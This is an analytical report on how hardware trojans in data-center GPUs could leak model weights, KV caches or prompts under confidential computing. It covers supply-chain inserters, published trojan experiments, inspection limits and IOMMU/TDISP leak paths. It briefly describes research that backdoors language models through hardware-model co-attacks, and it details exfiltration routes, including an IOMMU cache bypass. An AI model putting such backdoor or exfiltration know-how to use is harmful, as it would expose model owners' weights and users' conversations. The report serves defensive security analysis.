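
The main difficulty for an attacker is the size of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models in 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, most of which are weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB, so it needs at least 14 H100s with 72 GB of protected memory each. A trojan in one GPU would have access to only that GPU's share of the model. To steal the whole model, an attacker would need trojans throughout the group, which is much easier if every chip of that type has one.

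The attacker would also have to work out which bytes belonged to which tensor, which is the step that *CloakLM* tries to make harder.

The GPU overwrites most activations within moments, and the KV cache lasts only as long as the serving software keeps the conversation, so an attacker who missed them usually couldn't recover them later. Activations are also specific to one user's request, so the trojan would have to keep leaking data for as long as the attacker wanted to spy on users.

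They can take up a lot of space too. For each token, the KV cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with eight parallel units, called heads, that store two sets of 128 numbers for every token. Each number takes two bytes, which gives 327,680 bytes per token, or about 330 megabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

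The GPU also handles prompts and outputs as token numbers, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into words. At four bytes each, 1,000 tokens take up only 4 kilobytes, so a leak far too slow to steal a model could still expose many conversations. An attacker who wanted to read conversations would have little reason to collect activations, because recovering text from them takes more work.

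A trojan could leak the owner's entire model in a single theft, and removing the chip afterward would not undo the loss. Users would lose more data with each request the chip processed.

### Who could insert the trojan

NVIDIA designs its GPUs, but other companies manufacture them and supply some of the tools and components. Anyone inserting this trojan would need access to the design or the chip, and would need to know where plaintext passes and how data leaves the GPU.

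| Possible inserter | What they handle | What they would need to know or overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Design insider | NVIDIA's own description of the circuits | Already has much of the knowledge, but colleagues review and test the design |
| Supplier of a licensed circuit block | One ready-made part of the chip | How NVIDIA connects the block, and whether plaintext passes through it |
| Design-tool vendor | Software that turns the design into gates and a physical layout | Which parts of a customer's design handle protected data |
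| Foundry | The finished layout, the masks that print it and the silicon wafers | What each group of circuits does, which the layout does not explain |
| Packager | The finished GPU die and its memory stacks | How the parts connect, and how to reach the PCIe link without changing the die |

*SENTAUR* attributes the use of outside blocks and tools to deadlines and limited resources, and says that blocks supplied as high-level descriptions are easier to tamper with because they are easy to adapt. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), which presents a method for finding trojans in chip designs, assumes an attacker at a block supplier or an outsourced design firm. The buyer receives a netlist, a list of the block's gates and their connections, but has no trusted version to compare it with. NVIDIA would be in this position with a licensed block, and a cloud customer would not have the netlist at all.

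Whether the block can access plaintext depends on its location. A block that handles data only after the copy engines have encrypted it would receive only ciphertext, so its supplier would need another route to the plaintext.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) considers changes made during or after the handover of a chip design to a foundry. It acknowledges that a fully malicious foundry could alter almost anything, but studies a weaker attacker who swaps one standard cell (a small ready-made circuit) for another from the same library. One person with access to the design files could make the swap, whether a foundry employee or an outsider who intercepts them. That makes the attack easier to attempt, but it does not show that such a small change could make a GPU leak tensors. The attacker would also have to know which of an H100's about 80 billion transistors to target.

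ANSSI's category of supply-chain attackers includes those powerful enough to coerce suppliers. A government with that power might be able to obtain design information from one company and use it to insert the trojan at another.

Whoever inserted the trojan would also need someone to collect the data on the servers where the chips ended up. A change to the design or the masks would affect every chip made from them, so some would be more likely to reach the right servers, but anyone who bought a GPU to examine it would also have the trojan. Tampering with individual packages would leave fewer altered chips to be found, but the attacker would have to get them to the right customer.

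Changing the circuits may not be necessary. Malicious firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature might have much the same effect.

### Trojans and accidental bugs

A design mistake could also make a GPU write plaintext to shared memory, and someone looking only at the leaked data could not tell whether a mistake or a trojan caused the leak.

Accidental flaws are better documented than sabotage. ANSSI writes that attackers have regularly circumvented confidential computing protections over the past decade. Its examples include a flaw that Google's security team reported in 2024, in how AMD processors verified the signatures on their microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor. These cases concern CPUs, and none involves a GPU failing to encrypt its output, but they show that a chip's own security checks can fail without sabotage.

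An accidental leak would be harder to exploit, because an attacker would first have to find it. It might also expose useless data or occur too rarely to matter. A trojan's designer would choose what to leak and could give the host's software the location of the leaked data.

If engineers find a bug, the vendor can look for a firmware workaround or correct the next version of the chip. A trojan would need the same repairs, but it would also be a reason to distrust everything else from the same source, including other chips and possibly the fix itself.

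Investigators might never establish whether a flaw was deliberate or accidental, since a saboteur could make a planted flaw look like a mistake. The customer can act without knowing, because a check that catches plaintext leaving the GPU would work in either case.

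## Trojans that researchers have built, and how well inspection finds them

The experiment closest to a weight-stealing GPU used two Wi-Fi boards and models no larger than 22 megabytes. Other researchers have built trojans that switch off a processor's memory protection or change a model's answers. None of this work used a data-center GPU, so each result is evidence for only part of the attack.

### Stealing weights over Wi-Fi

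*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojan in a small wireless device that runs an AI model on its own accelerator. The trojan reads the model's weights from memory and hides one byte of them in the opening signal of every Wi-Fi frame the device sends. A thief within radio range records the frames and reassembles the model. The error rate at the device's normal Wi-Fi partner stayed the same, so the leak went undetected there.

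The trojan leaked 3,105 bytes per second when the device sent full-size frames. Barbaza and colleagues tried it on four small models, one of them in two versions. The last column below is their time for one copy multiplied by the number of copies a thief with a weak signal might need.

| Model | Task | Size | One copy | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | Handwritten digits | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds | 20 seconds (1 copy) |
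| LeNet-5, 32-bit | Handwritten digits | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds | 4 minutes (3 copies) |
| YOLO11n | Objects in images | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes | Up to 8.4 hours (9 copies) |
| DVS128 Gesture network | Hand and arm gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes | Up to 13.7 hours (9 copies) |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Photographs | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes | Up to 17.7 hours (9 copies) |

Radio noise flips some of the stolen bits. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and a single copy of each model was as accurate as the original. At the weakest signal that still supports fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, and every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5 became much less accurate. The thief can correct these errors by collecting several copies of the model and keeping the most common value of each bit.

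The prototype had no AI accelerator because the board's programmable chip was too small to hold one, so Barbaza and colleagues supplied the weights from outside. They demonstrated the leak and the recovery of the model, but they did not show a trojan taking weights from the memory of a working accelerator, which is the most important step for a GPU. They argue that the attack would work on any accelerator, because all of them hold weights in on-chip memory. An H100 keeps most of its weights in HBM beside the processor die, but it has to bring them onto the die to use them, so the argument probably applies to it too.

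At 3,105 bytes per second, the Wi-Fi trojan would take about nine months to leak the 72 GB in one H100's protected memory, though it could send a 256-bit encryption key in about a hundredth of a second. A GPU trojan would have the PCIe link, which is roughly 18 million times faster at the speed that Yin and Wang measured. PCIe also detects and resends corrupted packets, so an attacker would not need to collect extra copies.

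### Switching off memory protection

An older experiment comes closer to how a GPU trojan and its host software would divide the work. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) describes a modified version of Leon3, an open-source processor design, running Linux on a development board with a network connection. One modification let an unprivileged program read and write all of the computer's memory, including the operating system's, and the program used this access to take full control of the machine. The modification added only 0.05% to the processor's logic gates, because the hardware only had to stop enforcing memory protection and software did the rest.

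A second change added 0.08% and let hidden code run inside the processor. King and colleagues used it for a login backdoor, which took 1,341 gates, and for a program that stole passwords and sent them over the network. They could read memory easily, but had more trouble finding the passwords "within a swamp of random data", so they searched for the text that programs display when asking for a password. An attacker collecting tensors from host memory would have a similar problem, but the trojan's designer could choose in advance where the data would go.

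A much smaller change can break an access check. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, researchers laid out a complete chip around Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor, in two manufacturing processes. They replaced three cells in the 65-nanometer version and two in the 28-nanometer version with cells that have the opposite logic. The processor then treated every program as if it had the highest privilege level. The researchers confirmed this by simulating the finished layout, but did not manufacture the chip.

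Both experiments concern CPUs, but the GPU's protected region also depends on circuits that decide whether to allow an access, and a small change could probably disable one of them. It is less clear that this would produce a useful leak. The Ibex trojan is always on, so anyone who ran a program that tried to exceed its privileges would discover it. A GPU that stopped encrypting would also be discovered. To send an extra copy without disturbing the normal transfer, a trojan would have to select data, generate addresses and issue its own writes, and nobody has published a gate count for that.

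Percentages from these small processors are also a poor guide to GPUs. King's 1,341 gates would be a tiny share of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but a GPU trojan might need many more gates, or copies in several engines.

### Changing a model's answers

Most published trojans for AI hardware make a model give wrong answers rather than leak the model. They are relevant to leaks mainly because their designers measured how much circuitry an accelerator trojan needs.

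In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design for programmable chips. The trojan replaced 30 of a traffic-sign model's parameters as they streamed into the accelerator, which made the system read stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image. It added 0.24% to the circuit and did not slow it down. The model still passed cryptographic checks because the stored copy never changed.

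Chip manufacturers usually don't know which models their chips will run, so Warnecke and colleagues designed their trojan to stay inactive until someone loaded the replacement parameters in the field. The attacker therefore has to corrupt the chip and later gain access to the device. A trojan that copies weights could spare the attacker some of this work, because copying a model doesn't require understanding it. The trojan would still need help from outside the chip, which a hostile host could provide.

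*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack between the model and the chip. It adjusts a few of the model's neurons to react strongly to a small square in an image, and adds a circuit that monitors those neurons and changes the final answer. The edited model misclassified at most 0.6% of images containing the square as the attacker intended when it ran on ordinary hardware, compared with 93% to 100% on hardware with the trojan. The single-neuron version of the circuit added an estimated 0.08% or less to the accelerator's area, based on design software for an old 45-nanometer process.

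*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria et al., November 2026) extended the method to language models and tested it on three models and three tasks. Attacks meant to make a model refuse requests worked up to 99.5% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt, and up to 99.9% when the model produced the trigger itself.

HAMLOCK's threat model covers custom chips for small devices and explicitly excludes commercial GPUs. On an accelerator that runs many models, the attacker must also control the vendor's software so that the altered neurons run on the altered circuits. A cloud operator could not easily control that software in confidential mode, because the driver runs inside the CVM. The results show that a small circuit can recognize a pattern in an accelerator's data and act on it, but not that it could move gigabytes of data across the chip to the PCIe link.

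### Functional tests

Functional testing gives a chip inputs and checks its outputs. It works well for manufacturing defects, which tend to produce wrong answers. A leaking GPU would still produce correct answers, so it would pass a test that checks only the results of a calculation.

A trojan that waits for a particular condition is even harder to find, because the tester would have to create that condition by chance. Amgain and colleagues (2025) argue that this is nearly impossible because a neural network has so many possible internal states, but neither their paper nor its 2026 follow-up included physical hardware tests. Barbaza and colleagues didn't test their argument either. Their trojan is always active, so the tester doesn't need to trigger it, but the standard tools for generating test inputs need a gate-level description of the chip, which its owner doesn't have.

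In all of these studies, the researchers assessed trojans they had built themselves, and they have an interest in calling them undetectable. Their claim that the trojans are small rests on design-tool reports and is fairly solid, but their claim that no tester would find them is mostly a prediction.

Buyers can still test a chip's security features. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, would have organizations test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They would catch a protection that had failed completely, but could miss one that fails only on command.

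Anyone with the design files can look for the trojan before manufacturing starts by using information-flow tracking, which follows sensitive data through a design to check that it never reaches a forbidden place. Barbaza and colleagues concede that this method could expose the connection between their weight memory and the Wi-Fi transmitter. In a GPU, the equivalent would be a path from the protected region to the PCIe link that bypasses encryption, which is a well-defined target. Only NVIDIA and the companies it trusts with the design could run this check, and they would have to include every block bought from a supplier.

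Other design checks look for suspicious structures in the circuit, with less encouraging results. The language-model attack got past the structural tools that its designers tried, even though they made no special effort to evade them. AI may improve this kind of review. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) describes an automated workflow that analyzed the design code of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from NVIDIA, in simulation and suggested local fixes. The security analysis was limited, covered a chip much simpler than a GPU, and did not measure how many planted trojans the workflow could find.

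### Comparing a chip with a trusted one

A trojan's extra circuits use power, give off heat and radio waves, and may slightly delay the chip's signals. In side-channel comparison, testers measure power use, heat, radio waves and signal delays on chips known to be clean, then look for chips with different readings.

To be detected by its power use, a trojan has to stand out from the ordinary variation between chips. Amgain and colleagues put HAMLOCK's extra power at 1.14% for one model and about 0.02% for the others they tested. Barbaza and colleagues saw no appreciable increase in power. These results suggest that such trojans would be hard to detect by comparing total power, though a test aimed at one part of the chip might do better. A GPU trojan would use more power while sending data than while waiting, so a tester who happened to measure power during a leak would have a better chance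 of detecting it.

Finding a clean chip is the bigger problem. If someone inserted the trojan into the design or the manufacturing masks, every GPU of that type would contain it, and comparing them would not reveal it. Warnecke and colleagues make the same point about accelerators from a malicious designer or supplier, where no trustworthy version exists. Comparison works better for detecting tampering with individual chips after manufacturing, because unaltered ones are then available.

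### Photographing the silicon

Imaging compares a manufactured chip with its design files, so it doesn't require a clean chip. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) ran the best public test of this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, using four research chips and the original layout of each. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so one team instead made ten small changes to each chip's design files. The other team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

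The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare each standard cell with the layout. These are the detection counts that Puschner and colleagues presented:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
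| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | About 34 hours | About 23 hours | About 53 hours | About 36 hours |

Inspection found 37 of the 40 changes (93%). The three it missed were half of the replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest feature size tested and the one closest to a modern GPU's.

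Puschner and colleagues hoped that sharper images and better software would reveal the three changes missed in 2023. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalyzed the same images with a new method of comparing cells, which found every planted change on all four chips and gave fewer false alarms on three of them. But the method cannot distinguish cells that have different functions and look identical in these images. The 28-nanometer process has five pairs of such cells, and the 90- and 40-nanometer processes have one pair each. The Ibex backdoor used cells of this kind, so the method would have missed it.

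This limit applies to the type of image in the dataset. Electron microscopy that also shows how the silicon was chemically treated could tell some of the pairs apart, but doing this evenly across a whole chip would be expensive. For future chips, designers could take the cheaper step of identifying the look-alike cells and avoiding them, which should have little effect on size or speed. This would not help anyone inspect current chips.

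### Inspecting an H100

Both imaging studies stop at 28 nanometers, and neither covers a package that combines a processor with stacks of memory. NVIDIA's H100 is made on a process several generations newer, with much smaller cells. Detection was noticeably harder at 28 nanometers than at 40, and that trend is unlikely to reverse at smaller sizes.

The H100 die is also large, at about 814 square millimeters. If imaging took as long per square millimeter as it did at 28 nanometers, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover it, and the original software would raise some 300,000 false alarms. The newer comparison method would raise fewer, but the H100's smaller cells would require more effort. A laboratory could divide the work among many microscopes or examine only the blocks that handle protected data. This rough estimate suggests that routine inspection is impractical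 but that a single well-funded investigation is feasible.

Imaging destroys the chip, so nobody can inspect a GPU and then use it. X-ray methods leave the chip intact, but they either require a synchrotron, which is a type of particle accelerator, or show too little detail. A buyer has to destroy a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a fraction f of the chips contains a trojan and the inspectors never miss one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n chips is

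1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If every chip is affected, inspecting one is enough. If 1% are affected, a sample of ten has a 10% chance of including an affected chip, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. Larger samples don't help find look-alike cells, which would be invisible in every chip.

The comparison also assumes that the layout is clean. It would find a trojan that the foundry added, but not one that an insider or supplier added to the design earlier, because the trojan would be in the layout too and the chip would match it.

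The SL5 draft asks organizations to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using techniques such as radiography, materials analysis and electrical testing. These can reveal counterfeits, added components and chip packages that have been opened, but judging by the studies above, they are unlikely to reveal a few changed cells inside a die. Monitoring what a GPU writes while it runs may be more practical, because it checks for the leak directly.

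### How likely is such a trojan?

Groups that plan for attacks by governments consider hardware trojans plausible. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It lists hardware supply-chain attacks among the techniques that defenders neglect, partly because responsibility is spread across many vendors. Its examples are cables, cooling and power systems, which are easier to tamper with than the inside of a GPU. It describes equipment manufactured in China as especially risky, without treating products from elsewhere as safe.

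Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard to defend against an operation equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They write that someone able to modify a chip during manufacturing could install "hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the US government to track AI components from the factory to the data center, including their shipping routes, and to consider a list of trusted suppliers. Nevo doubts that companies will do enough by themselves, because a backdoor that a foreign power saves for wartime does its victims no harm in peacetime.

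These documents describe what a determined state could do. They contain no evidence that a state has put a trojan in a GPU, and their planning assumptions are not estimates of how likely that is.

One reason to think such an attack unlikely is its cost. King and colleagues acknowledged that modifying a chip is expensive and ruled out amateurs as attackers, though they expected governments and organized criminals to pay if the reward was large enough. According to the University of Illinois' *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware*, InfoWorld wrote at the time that their attack would take a lot of work to carry out in the real world. An attacker would also have to act long before knowing which models the chips would run or who would buy them. There are cheaper ways to get the same secrets, including TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that uses inexpensive equipment to read data from a server's memory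 wiring.

History fits this view fairly well. King and colleagues list earlier cases of tampering, such as Soviet agents modifying typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and new hard drives that arrived with malicious software, but none involved malicious circuits in a chip. Amgain and colleagues cite reports of backdoors in military-grade programmable chips, but concede that trojans in AI accelerators have not been widely observed. An undocumented way into a chip can also be a test feature its maker left in.

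The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence against such trojans, because few people outside the manufacturers have the design files and no published study has inspected a chip as large or as advanced as an H100. It is stronger evidence against widespread, careless trojans, which someone would probably have found by accident, than against a rare one that a state kept for important targets.

Warnecke and colleagues argue that one rogue participant in the supply chain is often enough to insert a trojan, and the Ibex researchers reached a similar conclusion about swapping cells. Designing a trojan that leaks useful data from a GPU, and having someone in place to collect it, is a much bigger project. For most companies, ordinary hacking and dishonest insiders are far more probable threats. But if a foreign government would spend a billion dollars to get a developer's model, that developer can't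 rule out a trojan because of the cost.

### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20 in July 2025, citing "serious security issues". Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), reported that the regulator asked the company to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and to submit documents.

The regulator published no technical evidence with the summons. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) reports that its stated worry was an American proposal to build tracking and positioning functions into advanced chips sold abroad. The proposal concerned future chips and does not show that the H20 already had such a function. Even a sympathetic article in the state-run *China Daily*, Ma's *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (2025), cited experts who described the harm to NVIDIA's business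 only on the condition that the risks were "validated". Experts in zhangxinyue's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* (2025) called the meeting an early supervisory step rather than a formal investigation.

The timing gave reason to suspect a political motive. Washington had just cleared the H20 for export to China, and The Star's *Nvidia denies back-door features in its H20 chips* (2025) called the summons a surprise. China had also been investigating NVIDIA under its antimonopoly law since December 2024. The concern may still have been sincere, since a government might well worry about chips from a rival country whose legislators want the chips tracked.

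NVIDIA's denial can't settle the matter either, because the company would lose sales if it admitted to a backdoor. Read literally, the denial covers only backdoors in NVIDIA's chips "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", and a trojan that writes tensors to host memory needs no remote access to the GPU.

No known technical finding has confirmed or refuted the accusation since. Chinese-owned companies were still buying NVIDIA's most advanced chips in November 2026 through businesses in California, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. This suggests the accusation did not deter every Chinese buyer, but a company short of computing power might buy the chips even if it doubted they were safe.

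## Which host memory the GPU can write to

On servers that use bounce buffers, the GPU can write to shared pages, which the host can read. TDISP is a newer standard that lets the GPU access a CVM's private pages directly. It would better protect the link between the GPU and the CVM, but a trojan could still leak data and would have access to more of it.

### How the IOMMU handles a write

When a program on the CPU accesses memory, the CPU's memory management unit checks whether the access is allowed. A GPU's DMA requests bypass that unit, as Zhu, Kim and colleagues explain in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (2016), so the IOMMU has to check them.

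The IOMMU uses a table that translates device addresses, which are the addresses the GPU uses, into physical memory addresses. Each entry covers one page and records whether the device may read or write there. Suppose that a page holds 4,096 bytes and the GPU asks to write to device address 20,580, which is byte 100 of page 5 (counting from zero). If the table maps page 5 to physical page 812 and allows writing, the data goes to this address:

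812 × 4,096 + 100 = 3,326,052

If page 5 has no entry, the IOMMU blocks the write, whatever data it contains.

The IOMMU caches recent translations to save time. Software that deletes an entry from the table must also clear the cached copy, or the device can keep using the old translation.

### Why an ordinary GPU can reach only shared pages

AMD's SEV-SNP adds a second check. According to AMD (2023), a Reverse Map Table records the owner of every page. A CVM's private pages belong to that CVM, while its shared pages count as the hypervisor's. After the IOMMU translates an address, it looks up the page's owner and treats a request from an ordinary device as if it came from host software. The check therefore blocks the GPU from private pages, just as it blocks the host.

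Intel's TDX has a similar division. The CVM sets a bit in its own page tables to choose whether it accesses a page as private or shared, according to Linux kernel documentation. The first generation of TDX does not let devices read or write a CVM's private memory, according to an Intel white paper. The kernel's page on *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* warns that the hypervisor entirely controls what is in shared pages, and that a CVM must never keep sensitive data there.

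These rules even help a trojan in one respect. The GPU can reach only memory that is also open to the host, so a trojan doesn't have to search for a page that the host can read.

The rules also depend on the CPU being trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists PCIe devices as untrusted but assumes that AMD has not built backdoors into its silicon. A customer worried about a trojan in the GPU is therefore relying on a second manufacturer, the CPU's, to contain it.

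### Where the plaintext could land

A trojan could write to several parts of host memory, which differ in what the IOMMU allows and in who can read the plaintext.

| Location | Does the IOMMU allow the write? | Who can read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Active bounce buffer | Yes, because normal transfers need it | Host and CVM |
| Shared page not in use | Yes, if the GPU's table includes the page | Host and CVM |
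| Host memory outside the CVM | Only if the hypervisor adds an entry | Host |
| The CVM's private pages | No, unless the CVM has admitted the GPU through TDISP | CVM |

An active bounce buffer is the most readily available memory, but the CVM is using it too. If the trojan overwrote ciphertext that the CVM had not yet read, the transfer would fail, so the trojan would have to write to a part of the buffer that held nothing the CVM still needed.

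Unused shared pages avoid that conflict. Buffers are idle between transfers, and a CVM also shares pages for purposes unrelated to the GPU. *CVM-Store* (2026), a proposal for secure storage, notes that CVMs generally rely on bounce buffers for input and output.

The GPU's IOMMU table determines whether it can reach those other pages. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a GPU can traditionally access the memory of its assigned virtual machine and any addresses that the hypervisor adds, and that TDX and SEV-SNP limit this access to the CVM's shared pages. Taken literally, this means the GPU could also access a page shared for network traffic, though a particular server may map fewer pages for it.

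The IOMMU would allow the GPU's writes in both cases. The CVM could find the plaintext by checking pages it isn't using, but its normal operation doesn't require this.

The GPU needs the host's help to write to memory outside the CVM, which the customer's software cannot inspect. An honest hypervisor would have no reason to give a customer's GPU access to its memory, so the IOMMU would block the write.

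### What a hostile host can change

The hypervisor fills in the IOMMU's table for an ordinary device, so a hostile hypervisor can add its own memory to the table. *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022), an Intel conference presentation, places the IOMMU outside the trusted computing base for this kind of setup. The CPU would not block the new entry, because its extra checks protect private pages and these pages belong to the host.

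A hostile hypervisor can't use the same method to open the CVM's private pages to the GPU, because AMD's processors check who owns a page separately from the address table. The hypervisor could try to take a private page back by changing its entry in the Reverse Map Table, but the page's contents would still be encrypted. The change would also clear a mark the CVM had set on the page, and the CVM would get an error the next time it tried to use the page.

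The customer therefore cannot rely on the IOMMU to prevent a leak if the operator is the attacker. The IOMMU is more useful if the operator is honest and only the GPU is compromised, because it confines the trojan's writes to the CVM's shared pages, and an attacker would still have to break into the host to read them.

### How TDISP admits a GPU

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) removes the need for bounce buffers by letting a CVM admit a device into its trust boundary. It works with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts the PCIe link. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Intel (2023) describes TDX Connect as the CPU side of the same standard.

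Each end has a component that manages security. The device has a security module. On the CPU side, the AMD Secure Processor does this work for AMD, and a software component called the TDX module does it for Intel. AMD describes the process as follows:

1. **Connecting.** Host software finds that the device supports TDISP and asks the secure processor to connect to it. The secure processor and the device's security module set up an encrypted channel using SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's driver already uses with the GPU. Host software carries their messages but cannot read them. The two ends then agree on keys for the PCIe link.
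2. **Locking.** The host assigns the device to a CVM, and the secure processor tells the device to lock its settings. While locked, the device cannot use DMA. If anyone changes a setting that affects security, the device either refuses the change or enters an error state.
3. **Inspecting.** The CVM checks the device's certificates, which identify it and its manufacturer. It also checks a report on the device's firmware and settings, and a description of where the device's registers appear in memory. Because the settings are locked, the host can't alter them after the CVM has approved them.
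4. **Admitting.** If the CVM accepts the device, the secure processor records the decision in a table that the hypervisor cannot write to. The device enters its running state and may use DMA, including to the private pages that the CVM has opened to it.
5. **Releasing.** When the CVM has finished, the device must erase any private data before the host can assign it to someone else.

The host can interrupt this process or take the device back at any time, but it should not be able to substitute another device or change the settings unnoticed. But the device itself enforces the lock and erases the data, and the standard requires it to isolate the customer's work from the host. If a trojan in the device has changed the circuits that do this, TDISP gives the CPU no independent way to make them work correctly.

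### Where the link encryption ends

An IDE link runs between the device and the root port, which is the CPU's end of the PCIe connection. According to AMD, only these two components have the keys. A PCIe switch between them, or someone with a wiretap, sees only ciphertext and cannot change the traffic without one of the ends detecting it.

The root port decrypts each packet so that the CPU can act on it. If the packet is for a private page, the memory controller encrypts the data again with the CVM's key. If it is for a shared page, the host can read the contents.

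If a trojan sends a tensor from the GPU's protected memory to a shared page, the GPU encrypts the packet for the link and the root port decrypts it. The IOMMU then translates the address and, if it allows the write, the tensor arrives in host memory as plaintext. Link encryption would protect the tensor on the link, but not from an attacker who can read the shared page. It would also hide the leak from an investigator with a bus analyzer, who could have seen the plaintext on an unencrypted link.

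This attack works only if an admitted GPU can still write to shared pages. AMD's white paper does not say directly whether it can, but it says the IOMMU treats an admitted device's requests as if they came from the CVM. Since a CVM can write to its own shared pages, the device presumably can too. The CVM might be able to prevent this by leaving the shared pages out of the page tables it supplies for the device.

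Such a limit might not cover every request. Gu and colleagues explain that encrypted PCIe packets carry a marker called the T-bit, which identifies a transaction as trusted. The GPU builds its own packets, so a trojan could probably send some without the marker. If the CPU handled those as requests from an ordinary device, the hypervisor's table would again determine which memory they could reach. Whether the CPU would do this depends on its implementation, and nobody has published a test with a malicious GPU.

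### What the customer gains and risks

TDISP improves protection against an attacker outside the two chips. Wiretaps on the PCIe link fail, and the host can observe less of the traffic between the CVM and the GPU. For example, the message headers that Gu and colleagues found in shared memory could move to private pages.

The risk of admitting a GPU is that it could then read private memory on the CPU side, which might hold customer records that no GPU program needed or the key to the stored weights. A trojan could copy this data to a shared page, or change the CVM's own code and data. With bounce buffers, a trojan can leak only what the CVM has sent to the GPU or what the GPU has calculated from it.

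How much private memory the GPU could reach depends on the software. AMD's design lets the CVM choose which private memory a device can access and what privilege level the device has within the CVM. Developers may find it easier to grant access to all private memory. One proposal on Linux kernel Patchwork for supporting AMD's design in Linux set up trusted DMA to cover the CVM's entire memory.

TDISP would also make a leak look more like normal traffic. Today a plaintext tensor in a shared page is clearly wrong. With direct access, the link and the CPU's memory controller would provide the encryption, so the GPU could routinely send tensors to private pages without encrypting them separately. A leaked copy would then differ from a legitimate one only in its destination.

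### What supports TDISP in late 2026

Hardware support for direct access is ahead of software support. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper lists direct access for Blackwell GPUs and describes it as a future alternative to bounce buffers on the B100 and B200. Direct access needs a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Hopper GPUs have to use bounce buffers.

AMD lists Trusted I/O through TDISP as a new feature of its EPYC 9005 server processors, and Intel has announced TDX Connect for its Xeon 6 processors.

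NVIDIA's drivers were slower to follow. The release notes for driver 580.65.06 (NVIDIA, August 2025) list confidential modes for Hopper GPUs, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. All of these modes use bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues found the same in release 590.

(The notes add that the RTX PRO 6000, unlike data-center GPUs with HBM, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips. This protects against someone probing the memory, but not against a trojan in the GPU.)

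Operating system support was also incomplete. In February, Intel (2026) still labeled its specification for communication between the CVM and the host a draft. The Linux kernel's *crypto/ccp* driver includes the first phase of AMD's support, which sets up link encryption. Kardashevskiy has proposed a patch that would let Linux in the CVM lock and accept a device. In October 2026, *CVM-Store* described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available".

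Most confidential GPU services therefore probably still use bounce buffers. A large cloud company could have support that it has not announced, but a customer should assume that the service uses shared pages unless the provider can show otherwise.

### Attacks that start from a device

Researchers have repeatedly attacked a computer's main memory from a device, sometimes without breaking any IOMMU rule. None of them used a GPU with a hardware trojan, but their results show how much a compromised device can do with the access it has.

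The 2019 Thunderclap project used a custom malicious device built on a programmable chip. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the device used DMA to exploit operating system flaws and gain higher privileges, even with the IOMMU on.

Zhu and colleagues had already used NVIDIA GPUs to attack the host. They assumed an attacker could briefly load code into the operating system's kernel, and then used the GPU to hide that access. In one attack, they altered NVIDIA's driver so that an ordinary GPU program could reach any page of CPU memory. In another, they replaced the code on a small management processor inside the GPU, which could then read and write CPU memory by itself. The second attack is closer to a trojan because it ran on a part of the GPU that normal programs do not use.

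Both attacks worked with the IOMMU switched off, as it was by default in several major Linux distributions at the time. Zhu and colleagues got past an active IOMMU by exploiting its cache. They added a forbidden translation to the IOMMU's table, had the GPU use it so that the IOMMU cached it, and then deleted it from the table. The GPU could still use the cached copy.

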